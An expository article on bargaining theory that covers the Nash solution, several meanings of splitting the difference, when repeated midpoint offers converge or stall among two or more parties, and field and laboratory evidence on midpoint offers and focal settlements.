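# Splitting the difference among several parties: when repeated compromise offers converge and when they fail

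## Bargaining, concessions and three kinds of midpoint

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement, but who prefer different agreements, try to settle on one. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two states over tariffs, and a buyer and a seller over a price. They usually start far apart and move closer through concessions. A concession is a new offer that is better for the other side than the previous one. At some point someone proposes to split the difference. This may be one of the parties, a mediator (who can propose terms but not impose them), or an arbitrator (whose decision is binding). Splitting the difference has several meanings, which can lead to different settlements.

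### The bargaining problem

The usual model goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the model for any number of parties. The analyst lists every possible agreement and gives it a utility for each party, a number that measures how much the party wants that outcome and reflects its attitude to risk. Each agreement becomes a point with one coordinate per party. The bargaining problem consists of the set of these points, S, and the disagreement point, d, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Every party must consent to an agreement in S, so any one of them can bring about d by refusing.

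The parties may also agree on lotteries. A couple torn between the park and the cinema can agree to toss a coin, which is worth to each of them the average of the two outings. Lotteries make S convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The outer edge of S is the Pareto frontier, where no party can gain unless another loses. Agreements on the frontier are called efficient.

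Negotiators more often think in terms of limits. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away, and the zone of agreement is the set of terms that every party would accept. Harvard's Program on Negotiation gives the example of a job candidate who would take $70,000 to $80,000 and an employer willing to pay $65,000 to $75,000, so the zone runs from $70,000 to $75,000. The zone can be empty, which Rowe calls a negative bargaining range in *More Terms in Negotiation*. The parties then will not settle unless at least one of them changes its reservation value.

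Most of what follows uses one example. A seller needs at least 60 for a machine, and a buyer would pay up to 140. Neither has anyone else to trade with. A sale at price p gives the seller a gain of p − 60 and the buyer a gain of 140 − p. These gains always add up to 80. This total gain from agreement over the disagreement point is called the surplus.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Every price from 60 to 140 leaves both parties better off than no sale, or at least no worse off. Economists long thought that theory could not pick one of these prices. Eric van Damme summed up this orthodox view at a Nobel seminar, recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). On this view, the bargaining problem is indeterminate, and the division depends on the parties' skill.

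Equilibrium alone does not determine how the parties divide the surplus. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Suppose the seller and the buyer each write down the share of the 80 they demand, and each gets it only if the demands total no more than 80. Otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 80 are then an equilibrium. This includes an even split of 40 each, but also a split in which the seller demands 70 and the buyer 10, since a buyer who asked for 11 would get nothing.

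Nash therefore asked what a reasonable solution should look like. He imposed four conditions. The agreement should not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility; it should be efficient; parties in symmetric positions should gain equally; and if some agreements that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the chosen one should stand. Only one rule meets all four. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

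(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

In the sale, the product of the buyer's and seller's gains is highest at a price of 100, where it is 1,600, compared with 1,575 at 95. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) still describes the Nash solution, which maximizes this product, as arguably the best known of all solutions. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) uses the same product for any number of players.

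The proof is short for two parties. Suppose the disagreement point is at zero and units are chosen so that the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Then no feasible point can have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line from that point to (1, 1) feasible, and points on that line close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So S fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that set, only (1, 1) is both efficient and symmetric. Under the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing agreements that nobody would have chosen does not change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution for S. This is the condition critics attack, and van Damme conceded that it is harder to defend than the others.

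Models of the haggling itself provide separate support. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys games in which two parties take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. If both parties value a gain one round later at a fraction δ of the same gain now, the party that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, or about 42 of the 80 when δ = 0.9. As the time between offers shrinks, the shares approach one half each. A more patient party gets more, so the equal split in this model depends on both parties being equally patient.

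### Three ways to split the difference

Suppose the seller's latest offer is 120 and the buyer's is 70. The offer midpoint, halfway between the latest offers, is 95. It is appealing because anyone can compute it without knowing what either side would accept, but this also means it depends only on the offers. If the seller were still asking 150, the midpoint would be 110, even though the machine and the two reservation values were the same. The midpoint can also fall outside the zone of agreement. Offers of 80 and 20 have a midpoint of 50, which is 10 less than the seller needs.

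The surplus midpoint divides the surplus equally between the parties. Here it is 100, where each side gains 40, whereas at 95 the seller gains 35 and the buyer 45. Finding the surplus midpoint requires knowing both reservation values, and each party has a reason to misstate its own.

The midpoint also depends on the point from which gains are measured. Suppose the buyer finds a rival seller whose terms would give the buyer a gain of 30. The buyer will now reject any price above 110, and the midpoint between 60 and 110 is 85. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call it naive to treat such an outside option as the disagreement payoff. In the alternating-offers model, with equally patient parties and little delay between offers, the price stays near 100 because the buyer already gains 40 there, so a threat to leave for 30 is not credible. An outside option worth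 50 would raise the buyer's gain only to 50, at a price of 90, whereas splitting the range from 60 to 90 would give a price of 75.

The remaining method averages the parties' best feasible outcomes. de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, defines a party's best outcome as the most it could get while every other party still receives at least its disagreement payoff. The average can be pictured as a lottery, which *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* describes for two parties as a fair coin toss that decides who dictates the terms. In the sale, the seller would charge 140 after winning the toss and the buyer would pay 60 after winning it, so each expects to gain 40.

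That equals the surplus midpoint because both parties value money linearly. An even chance of 60 or 140 is worth the same to them as 100 for certain. In the diagram, the frontier is a straight line from (80, 0) to (0, 80), and the average of its two ends lies on it. Nash also observed that when money serves as the measure of utility, the feasible gains form an isosceles right triangle and both bargainers make the same money profit. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, adds that on such triangles every solution that is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by the units of utility gives each party at least this average. Since no feasible agreement on a triangle gives one party more than the average without giving the other less, these solutions all coincide.

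The frontier becomes curved if the seller dislikes risk, so that a money gain of x is worth √x to the seller, while the buyer stays as before. The coin toss is then worth 40 to the buyer and ½√80, about 4.5, to the seller. A guaranteed price of 80 is worth the same to the seller but gives the buyer 60. Both therefore prefer any price between 80 and 100 to the coin toss, so the average of best outcomes now lies inside the frontier and is no longer efficient. Equal division of the money still gives a price of 100, but the Nash product is now largest at about 86.67, because the Nash solution favours a party whose opponent is more averse to risk.

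Kıbrıs works through a similar case, in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1. With linear utilities, the Nash tariff is ½. If the candidate's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff falls to ⅓, and the tariff that equalises the two utility gains is 0.38. Kıbrıs also shows that the equal-gain tariff depends on how utility is scaled. If both utilities are linear, doubling the numbers that represent the Union's preferences changes nothing about what the Union wants and leaves the Nash tariff at ½, but it raises the equal-gain tariff from ½ to ⅔. An equal share of the surplus is well defined when the parties measure their gains in a common currency, but otherwise somebody has to decide how one party's utility compares with another's.

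Nash's own example shows how money changes a bargain. Bill and Jack swap small possessions and cannot pay each other. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. If the same numbers were sums of money and the two could pay each other, their best trade would produce a total gain of 18, and each would get 9.

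When the average of best outcomes falls short of the frontier, the parties can still gain more, and solutions differ in how they divide the remaining gains. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give every party at least the average, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The statistician and negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed treating the average as a partial agreement and repeating the calculation from there.

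### Three meanings of "converge"

A sequence of compromise offers can converge in more than one sense: the gap between the offers may close, the terms on which it closes may be acceptable to every party, and those terms may be efficient.

Offers can converge on terms that one party should refuse. Suppose the seller needs at least 100 and the buyer would pay at most 90, so the zone of agreement is empty. If their offers stand at 130 and 50 and both move to the middle, they meet at 90, which leaves the seller 10 worse off than with no sale.

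Acceptable terms can also be wasteful. This cannot happen when price is the only issue and both sides value money linearly, because every price then yields the same total gain. It can happen when the delivery date is also negotiable. In the original example, early delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 5. If they negotiate only the price and settle at 100 with late delivery, each gains 40. At 110 with early delivery, the seller would gain 45 and the buyer 50. Rowe gives the example of a house sale in which the buyer would like the curtains and lawn furniture and the seller does not care about them.

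An efficient deal is not necessarily acceptable to both sides either. A sale at 50 still produces the full surplus of 80, but the buyer gains 90 and the seller loses 10.

Delay can also waste part of the surplus. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a version of the alternating-offers game in which both parties pay the same fixed cost for every round without agreement. If that cost is no more than a third of the surplus, some equilibria include refused offers before the deal, and the parties never recover the cost of the delay. Both parties are rational and fully informed, so this result counts against the common belief that such parties must bargain efficiently. The rules of the game also allow them to disagree forever.

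### Where the ideas came from

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published a theory of wage bargaining in 1930 in which the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. According to Harold Kuhn, Nash worked out his own theory as an undergraduate, in a paper for an elective course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed. Harsanyi (1956) compared the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, explains that once Harsanyi had put Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms, it implied the settlement with the largest product of gains. Nash had derived the same settlement from a set of abstract conditions.

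Raiffa's stepwise procedure dates from the early 1950s. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling addressed what the formal models left out. He examined when a bargainer can credibly commit to a position, and argued that parties often settle on a focal point, meaning terms that stand out enough that each party expects the other to expect them. An even split is an obvious candidate for a focal point.

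### What a third party changes

Two parties have one gap between them, and a step that narrows it brings both closer to agreement. Three parties who want budgets of 0, 30 and 90 have three gaps, with midpoints at 15, 45 and 60. The average of all three positions is 40, the median is 30, and the point halfway between the extremes is 45. If the party at 30 concedes to the one at 90 by moving up to 45, it moves away from the one at 0.

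With more than two parties, the average of best outcomes can still be calculated, but it guarantees each party a smaller share of its best outcome. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) gives each of N players 1/N of its best outcome plus (1 − 1/N) of its disagreement payoff. With three parties and nothing for anyone on disagreement, each gets a third of its best, which usually leaves more to bargain over. In an example from de Clippel, three parties can agree on payoffs of (15, 0, 0), (0, 15, 0), (10, 10, 0) or (0, 0, 10), or on any lottery among them. The average of best outcomes is (5, 5, 3.33), but other outcomes also have a fair claim to be the middle. An even lottery between the last two agreements gives (5, 5, 5), which is efficient and equal. The Nash solution is (6.67, 6.67, 3.33). Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic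 bargaining theory*, derive from five standard conditions a rule that gives everyone the average and divides the remainder equally, which here yields about (5.83, 5.83, 4.17).

*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) has a related difficulty with its own standard of equity. With two parties, the equitable outcomes are exactly the efficient ones that give everyone at least the average of best outcomes, but with three, an efficient outcome can pass that test without being equitable.

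All of this assumes that an agreement needs everyone. If two parties can form a coalition and close a deal without the third, what the outsider gets depends on which pair has formed. If three parties are dividing 90 and any two can decide, two of them can reject equal shares of 30 and agree on 45 each, but the excluded party can then offer one of those two 50. Raiffa, in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, calls such games wild and says they defy prediction. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, but that no model of the actual bargaining among more than two has become standard.

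## Splitting the gap between the latest offers

The simplest way to close a gap is for whoever has the next turn to propose the point halfway between the last two offers. Suppose the seller of the machine opens at 130 and the buyer answers with 70. The seller then proposes 100, the buyer 85, the seller 92.5, the buyer 88.75, and so on. Each new offer halves the gap, with the seller's offers falling and the buyer's rising toward 90.

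The midpoint of the opening offers and the midpoint of the surplus were both 100. The offers do not converge to 100 because the seller has to concede first, when the gap is widest. The seller gives up half of 60, the buyer then gives up half of 30, and in every later pair of concessions the seller again gives up twice as much as the buyer. In total, the seller comes down by 40 and the buyer goes up by 20. If the buyer had opened at 70 and the seller had answered with 130, the offers would have converged to 110.

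### Where the offers meet

If all the offers tend to L, substituting L into the rule gives L = (L + L)/2, which is true of every number and so doesn't identify the limit. Borwein, Borwein and Sims start from this problem in *On the Solution of Linear Mean Recurrences*, and one of their solutions is to find a quantity that the rule leaves unchanged. With two parties, this quantity is the older of the two latest offers plus twice the newer one. At the openings it is 130 + 2 × 70 = 270. One offer later it is 70 + 2 × 100 = 270, and then 100 + 2 × 85 = 270. The total never changes because twice the new offer always equals the sum of the two before it. As both offers approach L, the total approaches 3L, so 3L = 270 and L = 90. In general, the limit is one third of the first opening plus two thirds of the second.

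The argument carries over to n parties who take turns, each proposing the average of the last n offers. Those are its own previous offer and the latest offer of everyone else. Number the openings x₁ to xₙ in the order in which the parties make them, and consider the sum

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + nxₙ

After one more offer, the window of the latest n offers has moved along by one, and the same sum reads

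x₂ + 2x₃ + … + (n − 1)xₙ + nxₙ₊₁

Since xₙ₊₁ is the average of the n offers before it, nxₙ₊₁ equals x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Putting this into the second sum gives the first one back. Cut the Knot's *Limit of a Recursive Sequence*, a page on a mathematics website, then takes the constant sum to the limit, where every offer in it equals L:

L = (x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

This shows where the offers end up if they settle. They do settle, because each average lies between the highest and lowest of the last n offers. The highest therefore never rises, the lowest never falls, and further averages keep narrowing the range as long as the two differ. Borwein and colleagues prove that offers also settle under any fixed averaging rule that gives a value strictly between the highest and lowest offers, including one that uses geometric means.

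If three parties setting a budget open at 0, 60 and 90, in that order, their next offers are 50, 66.7, 68.9, 61.9 and 65.8, and the offers tend to (0 + 120 + 270)/6 = 65. If the same three people speak in the reverse order, the limit is (90 + 120 + 0)/6 = 35. Reversing the order lowers the limit by 30, although nobody's wishes have changed and the mean of the openings is 50 in both cases. If all three revised their positions at the same moment, each would move straight to 50, and the order would make no difference.

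Three parties can also carry over the two-party habit in more than one way. Each could split the difference between its own last offer and the most recent one. With openings of 0, 60 and 90, the offers then converge to 60. Or each could propose the midpoint of the other two parties' latest offers. The first opening then has no effect on the limit, which is 80. *On moving averages* (Bauschke, Sarada and Wang, 2012) gives the formula that covers all these cases. Each opening counts in proportion to the total weight that the rule gives to offers of the same age or older, so the last opening counts at least as much as any other.

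A few rules never produce agreement, the trivial case being that each party repeats its own last offer for ever. Jameson's *Recursive averages and the renewal theorem* gives the general condition: the offers can fail to converge when the ages of the offers being averaged, counted in turns, share a common factor greater than 1. For example, if four parties speak in turn and each averages the offers made two and four turns ago, the first and third parties use only their own and each other's offers, and so do the second and fourth. Each pair reaches its own compromise, and the rule does nothing to bring the two compromises together.

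### What an extreme opening earns

A party that knows the others will keep splitting the difference has a reason to open with an extreme offer. With two parties, each unit added to the first speaker's opening offer raises the result by a third of a unit, and each unit added to the second speaker's raises it by two thirds. With three parties, the effects are one sixth, one third and one half, in speaking order. For n parties, the last speaker's effect is 2/(n + 1) and the first speaker's is 2/(n(n + 1)), which shrinks much faster as n grows. Among ten parties, the last opening offer counts for about 18% of the result and the first for less than 2%.

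In the budget example, the party that wants 90 can get it by opening at 140. The party that wants 0 can't bring the result back to 65, because it would have to open at −150 and a budget cannot be negative. In the sale, a seller who speaks first and asks 160 instead of 130 raises the final price from 90 to 100. A buyer who recognizes the exaggeration can bring the price back to 90 by answering 55 instead of 70, so the second speaker needs to exaggerate only half as much as the first.

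If both sides exaggerate, the offers can also converge outside the zone of agreement. If the seller opens at 130 and the buyer answers with 20, the offers converge to about 56.7, but there is no deal because the seller needs at least 60. The seller would propose 75 and then 61.25, but would have to refuse to make the next offer of 57.8. The machine is worth 140 to the buyer, who would gladly have paid any of these prices but has no reason to say so while expecting the seller to keep halving the gap.

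### How concessions stall

Convergence depends on the concession weight, the fraction of the current gap that a party gives up in its next offer, which need not be one half. If the weight is w, the new gap is (1 − w) times the old one. When both parties concede half each time, seven offers bring the gap below 1% of its original size. At a constant weight of 0.3, this takes thirteen. Smaller steps also reduce the disadvantage of conceding first. If the openings are 130 and 70 and the party at 130 concedes first, the offers meet at 90 when the weight is one half, at about 94.7 when it is 0.3, and at about 98.4 when it is 0.1.

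Trouble starts when the weights shrink as the talks go on. After many offers, the remaining gap is the original gap multiplied by

(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃) …

As long as no weight reaches 1, this product tends to zero exactly when the sum w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + … grows without limit. *The Role of Persistent Graphs in the Agreement Seeking of Social Networks* (Shi and Johansson, 2011) uses this standard lemma to study how groups reach agreement. Weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the condition because their sum has no upper bound, but they close the gap slowly, taking 99 offers to reduce it to 1% of its original size.

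Weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not close the gap, because their sum never exceeds 0.65. The fractions of the gap left at each step are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, which have the form (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². When we multiply them, nearly everything cancels, and the product up to k = N is (N + 1)/(2N). This tends to one half, so the gap shrinks towards half its original size.

In the sale, the seller would come down from 130 to 115, the buyer would go up from 70 to 75, the seller would come down to 112.5, and the buyer would go up to 76.5. Both would keep conceding in every round, but the seller's offers would never fall below about 109.2 and the buyer's would never rise above about 79.2, even though every price between those two figures would suit both of them. The fact that both sides are still making concessions therefore does not show that they will eventually agree.

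With more parties, it matters who concedes to whom. The basic model is repeated averaging. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) notes that this model predates the 1970s, when Morris DeGroot and Keith Lehrer independently proposed it as a way for groups of experts to reach rational agreement.

In this model, all parties move at the same time, each to a weighted average of everyone's current positions, using fixed weights. If each party keeps some weight on its own position, they reach consensus exactly when at least one party influences all the others, directly or through other parties.

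This condition can hold even when some parties give in completely. If the party that wants a budget of 90 never moves, and the other two repeatedly close a fixed fraction of their remaining distance to 90, all three end at 90.

Shi and Johansson let the weights change over time. They call one party's influence on another persistent if its weights add up to infinity over time, and they prove that general agreement requires a chain of persistent influence from some one party to everyone else. Without such a chain, there are two groups that each give outsiders only a finite total weight, and eventually the remaining influence is too small to bring the groups together. Two parties can therefore agree with each other while making ever smaller concessions to a third that never close the gap. The model describes opinions and doesn't include reservation values, so it shows when positions merge but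 not whether each party would sign.

### Midpoint offers in the field

Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, looked for midpoint offers in seven real settings with complete records of offers and counteroffers. The largest dataset, 6,976,776 negotiations from 2012 and 2013, comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer answer a list price with a lower offer. Another 74,356 negotiations, over injury claims, come from a large American insurer. Six auction houses provided 21,734 negotiations over used cars, in which the highest bidder haggled with the seller after the bidding fell short of the seller's secret minimum. The other settings are tariff talks from the Torquay trade round of 1950–51, auto-rickshaw fares in Jaipur, house sales in Colorado, and a Spanish game show in which contestants had three minutes to buy an answer from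 a passer-by.

From the third offer on, the authors computed a concession weight for every offer:

(new offer − own previous offer) / (opponent's latest offer − own previous offer)

If a seller asks for 130, the buyer offers 70, and the seller comes down to 112, the seller has given up 18 of the 60 between their offers, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the party has not moved, and 1 means it has moved all the way to the opponent's offer. Since the weight has no units, it can be used to compare concessions in a negotiation over rupees with those in one over insurance claims.

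| Setting | Negotiations | Average concession weight at the third offer | Share of offers at the exact midpoint | Extra chance of acceptance at the midpoint (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 0.42 | 12% | 8.5 |
| Insurance claims | 74,356 | 0.29 | 4% | 21.9 |
| Tariffs | 44,048 | 0.44 | 17% | 6.8 |
| Used cars | 21,734 | 0.39 | 18% | 12.0 |
| Rickshaw fares | 2,058 | 0.28 | 19% | 5.7 (not significant) |
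| Game show | 204 | 0.32 | 14% | 15.1 |
| Houses | 176 | 0.71 | 8% | 15.8 (not significant) |

In all seven settings, the distribution of concession weights has a spike at one half, but the typical offer is less generous. Outside housing, the average weight was below one half in every round, so people typically stayed closer to their own last offer than to their opponent's. In the car negotiations, buyers conceded far more than sellers, with an average weight of 0.39 at the third offer (made by the buyer) and 0.18 at the fourth (made by the seller).

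An offer of exactly half the gap was more likely to be accepted than an offer of slightly more than half. Over most of the range, the chance of acceptance rises smoothly as offers become more generous, but it jumps at the midpoint. To measure the jump, the researchers compared midpoint offers with a smooth curve through acceptance rates at all concession weights, allowing for the round of bargaining. The estimate is positive in every setting and statistically significant in five. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that opponents are also less likely to walk away after a midpoint offer.

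These comparisons are mostly between offers that people chose to make, and negotiators who propose midpoints may differ in other ways from those who do not. The rickshaw study comes closest to an experiment because, in some of its negotiations, surveyors posing as passengers read their offers from a script. Midpoint offers again did better. The estimate was particularly large when the surveyor had made the first offer, but it was only marginally significant. Whether a scripted offer fell at the midpoint also depended on what the driver had just said.

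Two of the settings fit the definition only loosely. House sellers rarely made counteroffers, so the weight for house sales measures how far a buyer moved from a first bid towards the list price. In the tariff talks, countries exchanged few offers, and the authors treated a zero tariff as the opening request and the existing tariff as the opening offer. The spike in the tariff data therefore mostly reflects requests to cut a tariff in half, which is weaker evidence that negotiators were responding to an opponent's concession.

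The samples are also selective. They include only negotiations with at least three offers, which leaves out everyone who accepted or left sooner. Excluding sequences in which offers crossed or a party went back on a concession, along with a few inconsistent records, removed 19% of the insurance negotiations and 24% of those from the game show. The data are therefore useful for measuring the size of concessions but are a poor guide to how often people withdraw them.

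The recursion depends on one midpoint offer leading to another. In four of the six settings with enough offers to check, a midpoint reply was 9 to 14 percentage points more likely after an opponent's midpoint offer. In the car and rickshaw negotiations, there was almost no difference. Negotiations in these samples averaged between three and five and a half offers, so few came near the limit of one third and two thirds. In practice, the order of speaking therefore matters less than who accepts, and when. With openings of 130 and 70, for example, a buyer who accepts the first midpoint pays 100, but if the buyer instead proposes the next midpoint and the seller accepts it, the price is 85.

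### Why the midpoint between two offers could look fair

Laboratory subjects often divide a known sum equally, but this can't explain the offers in the seven settings, where nobody knew the whole surplus and a midpoint between two offers usually gives one side more of it than the other. Keniston and colleagues suggest two reasons why people would favour the midpoint anyway.

The first is an equilibrium in a game where the seller's cost and the buyer's value are private, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The parties take turns, and δ again measures their patience. If δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium in which the offer in round t is

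1/3 + (−1/2)^(t−1) × α, where α = 2(1 − δ)/(3(4 − δ))

Each offer in this sequence is the midpoint of the two before it. The parties keep to the sequence because each fears what the other would infer from a different offer. If the buyer proposes any other price, the seller concludes that the machine is worth the maximum of 1 to the buyer and holds out for a much higher price. Likewise, if the seller departs from the sequence, the buyer concludes that the seller's cost is 0. A more generous offer can therefore do worse than the midpoint, as in the field data.

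The same threat would also support other sequences of offers. According to the paper, a small change to the construction would have patient parties dividing each gap 60 to 40. The equilibrium therefore shows that rational bargainers could split the difference, but gives no reason to expect that they will. It also bears little resemblance to real haggling. With δ at 0.99, the first two offers are about 0.336 and 0.332, so the parties start almost in agreement, whereas in the eBay sample the average list price was $151 and the average first reply was $89.

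The second account, which the authors prefer, starts from what each side can infer from a refusal. Suppose a seller asks for $100 and the buyer refuses. Any rational buyer who values the item at less than $100 would refuse. A buyer who values it at more might have accepted, depending on what that buyer expected from the seller. So $100 is the highest value that the seller cannot rule out from the refusal alone. If the buyer then offers $50 and the seller refuses, $50 is likewise the lowest cost that the buyer cannot rule out. Both can therefore treat the range from $50 to $100 as the potential surplus, and a price of $75 divides it equally.

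This account also assumes that people care about equal division and that they learn only from refusals, ignoring how high or low the counteroffer was. The paper describes the second assumption as a realistic limit on how much people work out during a negotiation. The range can also be far from the true one. In the sale, the buyer refuses 130 even though the machine is worth 140 to the buyer, because a better offer may follow.

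The account implies that the latest refusals should matter more than earlier ones, and they do. In the car negotiations, 18% of offers fell at the midpoint of the latest two offers, while only 5% of the comparisons with earlier pairs showed a midpoint. The account also implies that people split the difference between public figures, not privately known ones. The data included some secret figures, such as car sellers' minimum prices and the insurer's own estimate of what a claim would cost. Offers clustered much less at the midpoint between a public offer and one of these secret figures than at the midpoint between two public offers.

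A simpler explanation, that midpoints are easy to calculate, may be partly right, but it does not explain why the other side is more willing to accept one, or why insurers and car dealers, who negotiate for a living, propose them too. Midpoints also don't seem to serve as final offers, since people often kept negotiating after one was refused. The paper does not claim to have ruled out either possibility.

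The field data suggest that an extreme opening offer gains less in practice than it does in the arithmetic, because people don't treat every pair of offers as a fair range. In the six settings where this could be checked, the third offer was less likely to be a midpoint when the buyer's opening was a very small fraction of the seller's. In the game show, the rickshaw fares and the house sales, midpoints were most common when the lower opening was 60% to 90% of the higher one. Injured plaintiffs often open with enormous demands, and insurers seldom answer with half, which could exceed anything a court would award. The habit of splitting the difference seems to depend on both openings being reasonable, which removes some of the reward for exaggeration. It is hard to tell from these data how much, because people who open with extreme offers may also face unusual opponents.

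### eBay and the laboratory

The eBay records in this study come from *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020), so the two papers are not independent evidence about eBay. The earlier paper describes bargaining over more than 25 million listings and includes the short negotiations that the later study leaves out. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when both sides know each other's values. Most of the others ended in a delayed agreement or in none. Existing models of private information can account for these outcomes, but they cannot explain why negotiators conceded gradually, answered concessions with concessions, preferred to make and accept midpoint offers, and sometimes gave up only after several rounds.

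Such late failures show that a shared habit of compromise does not guarantee a deal. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen used eBay offers to estimate bounds on buyers' and sellers' private values. They found that, for the median product, 43% of negotiations ended without a sale even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. eBay also limits each side to three offers, so a buyer and seller who concede slowly can run out of offers before they agree.

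A platform's rules alone might produce the pattern. On eBay people have to take turns, and in the other settings researchers often had to arrange the records into alternating offers. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment without this constraint. Pairs of subjects bargained by computer over three items and could make, accept or reject price offers at any time and in any order. On average, only half of the items were worth trading, so the subjects had to work out which items to trade as well as the price.

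Successful pairs took turns even though no rule required it, and the most common pattern was for each offer to close half of the remaining gap. This held for single items and for bundles, whether the subjects knew everything about the surplus, only its total size, or nothing. Because subjects could have made several offers in a row or waited for the other side, the experiment is better evidence of a convention than the eBay data are.

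The same experiment shows that halving the gap on each price separately does not help the parties find the right set of items. When subjects knew the total surplus but not which items produced it, they did nearly as well as fully informed subjects if they could make offers on bundles. If they had to negotiate item by item, they did about as badly as subjects who knew nothing. Knowing more about the surplus led to more agreements when the surplus was small. When the surplus was large, this knowledge brought out conflicting ideas of a fair share, and some subjects held out for their own terms until the negotiation failed.

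All of these offers passed between two sides, even in the tariff talks of the Torquay round, which brought many countries together. The tariff records cover 298 pairs of countries drawn from 37, and each sequence of offers concerns one country's request to another about the tariff on one product. Because none of these datasets follows three parties making offers on the same question, they cannot show which of the three-party rules people would use. A single habit in two-party bargaining is compatible with any of those rules. With openings of 0, 60 and 90, the first speaker's next offer would be 50 as the average of all three, 45 as the midpoint between its own offer and the latest one, or 75 as the midpoint between the other two.

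## Focal settlements in the laboratory

In the field data, midpoint offers did better than slightly more generous ones, even though hardly anyone knew the size of the surplus. They may have done better because each side expected the other to settle there, which would make the midpoint a focal point in the sense of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter controls what each person knows and what else might stand out.

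### Schelling's argument

The argument starts from a range of agreements that both parties prefer to no deal. In the sale of the machine, this is every price from 60 to 140. Suppose the buyer holds out for 90. Both know that the seller would rather take 90 than lose the sale, and that the buyer would rather pay 110 than lose the machine. Either could get a better price by insisting on it, if the other believed they would not back down.

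Each party's best demand therefore depends on what it expects the other to accept. Schelling concludes that the outcome must be "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat" (quoted in Crawford 2013, *Behavioural Economics*). Since the payoffs alone do not identify this point, the parties look for something conspicuous. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng 2020) retells an example in which two army commanders who want to avoid a battle both stop at a river. One army may end up with less land, but its commander accepts the river because no other line would occur to both sides.

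Schelling extended the argument to parties who can talk. If there is a fixed deadline, each side must eventually choose its position with no time left for a reply. If both can see which division they would settle on at that point, neither has a reason to accept a smaller share earlier.

The focal-point argument works well when the parties' interests coincide. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, telling them they would succeed only if their partner named the same side, and 36 of 42 chose heads. In bargaining, however, the parties want different agreements, and more than one division may stand out. An even split is also hard to interpret, since people may choose it because they like equality rather than because they expect others to choose it.

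### Two ways to divide equally

A 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, described in Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), shows how easily a second equal split arises. Ten pairs of undergraduates sat at a table and divided a dollar, and all ten pairs took 50 cents each. Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. An equal division of the chips, 30 each, is the Nash solution if utility is proportional to money. All ten pairs instead divided the chips 40 to 20, so that each player earned 40 cents. Their combined earnings were 80 cents, compared with the 90 cents they would have earned with 30 chips each.

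In 1979 Roth and Malouf ran an experiment that also removed the effect of attitudes to risk. Two players at separate computer terminals bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and without an agreement both players got nothing. Since each player could only win the prize or not, a cautious player and a gambler would both value the tickets in proportion to their number. The Nash solution therefore gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

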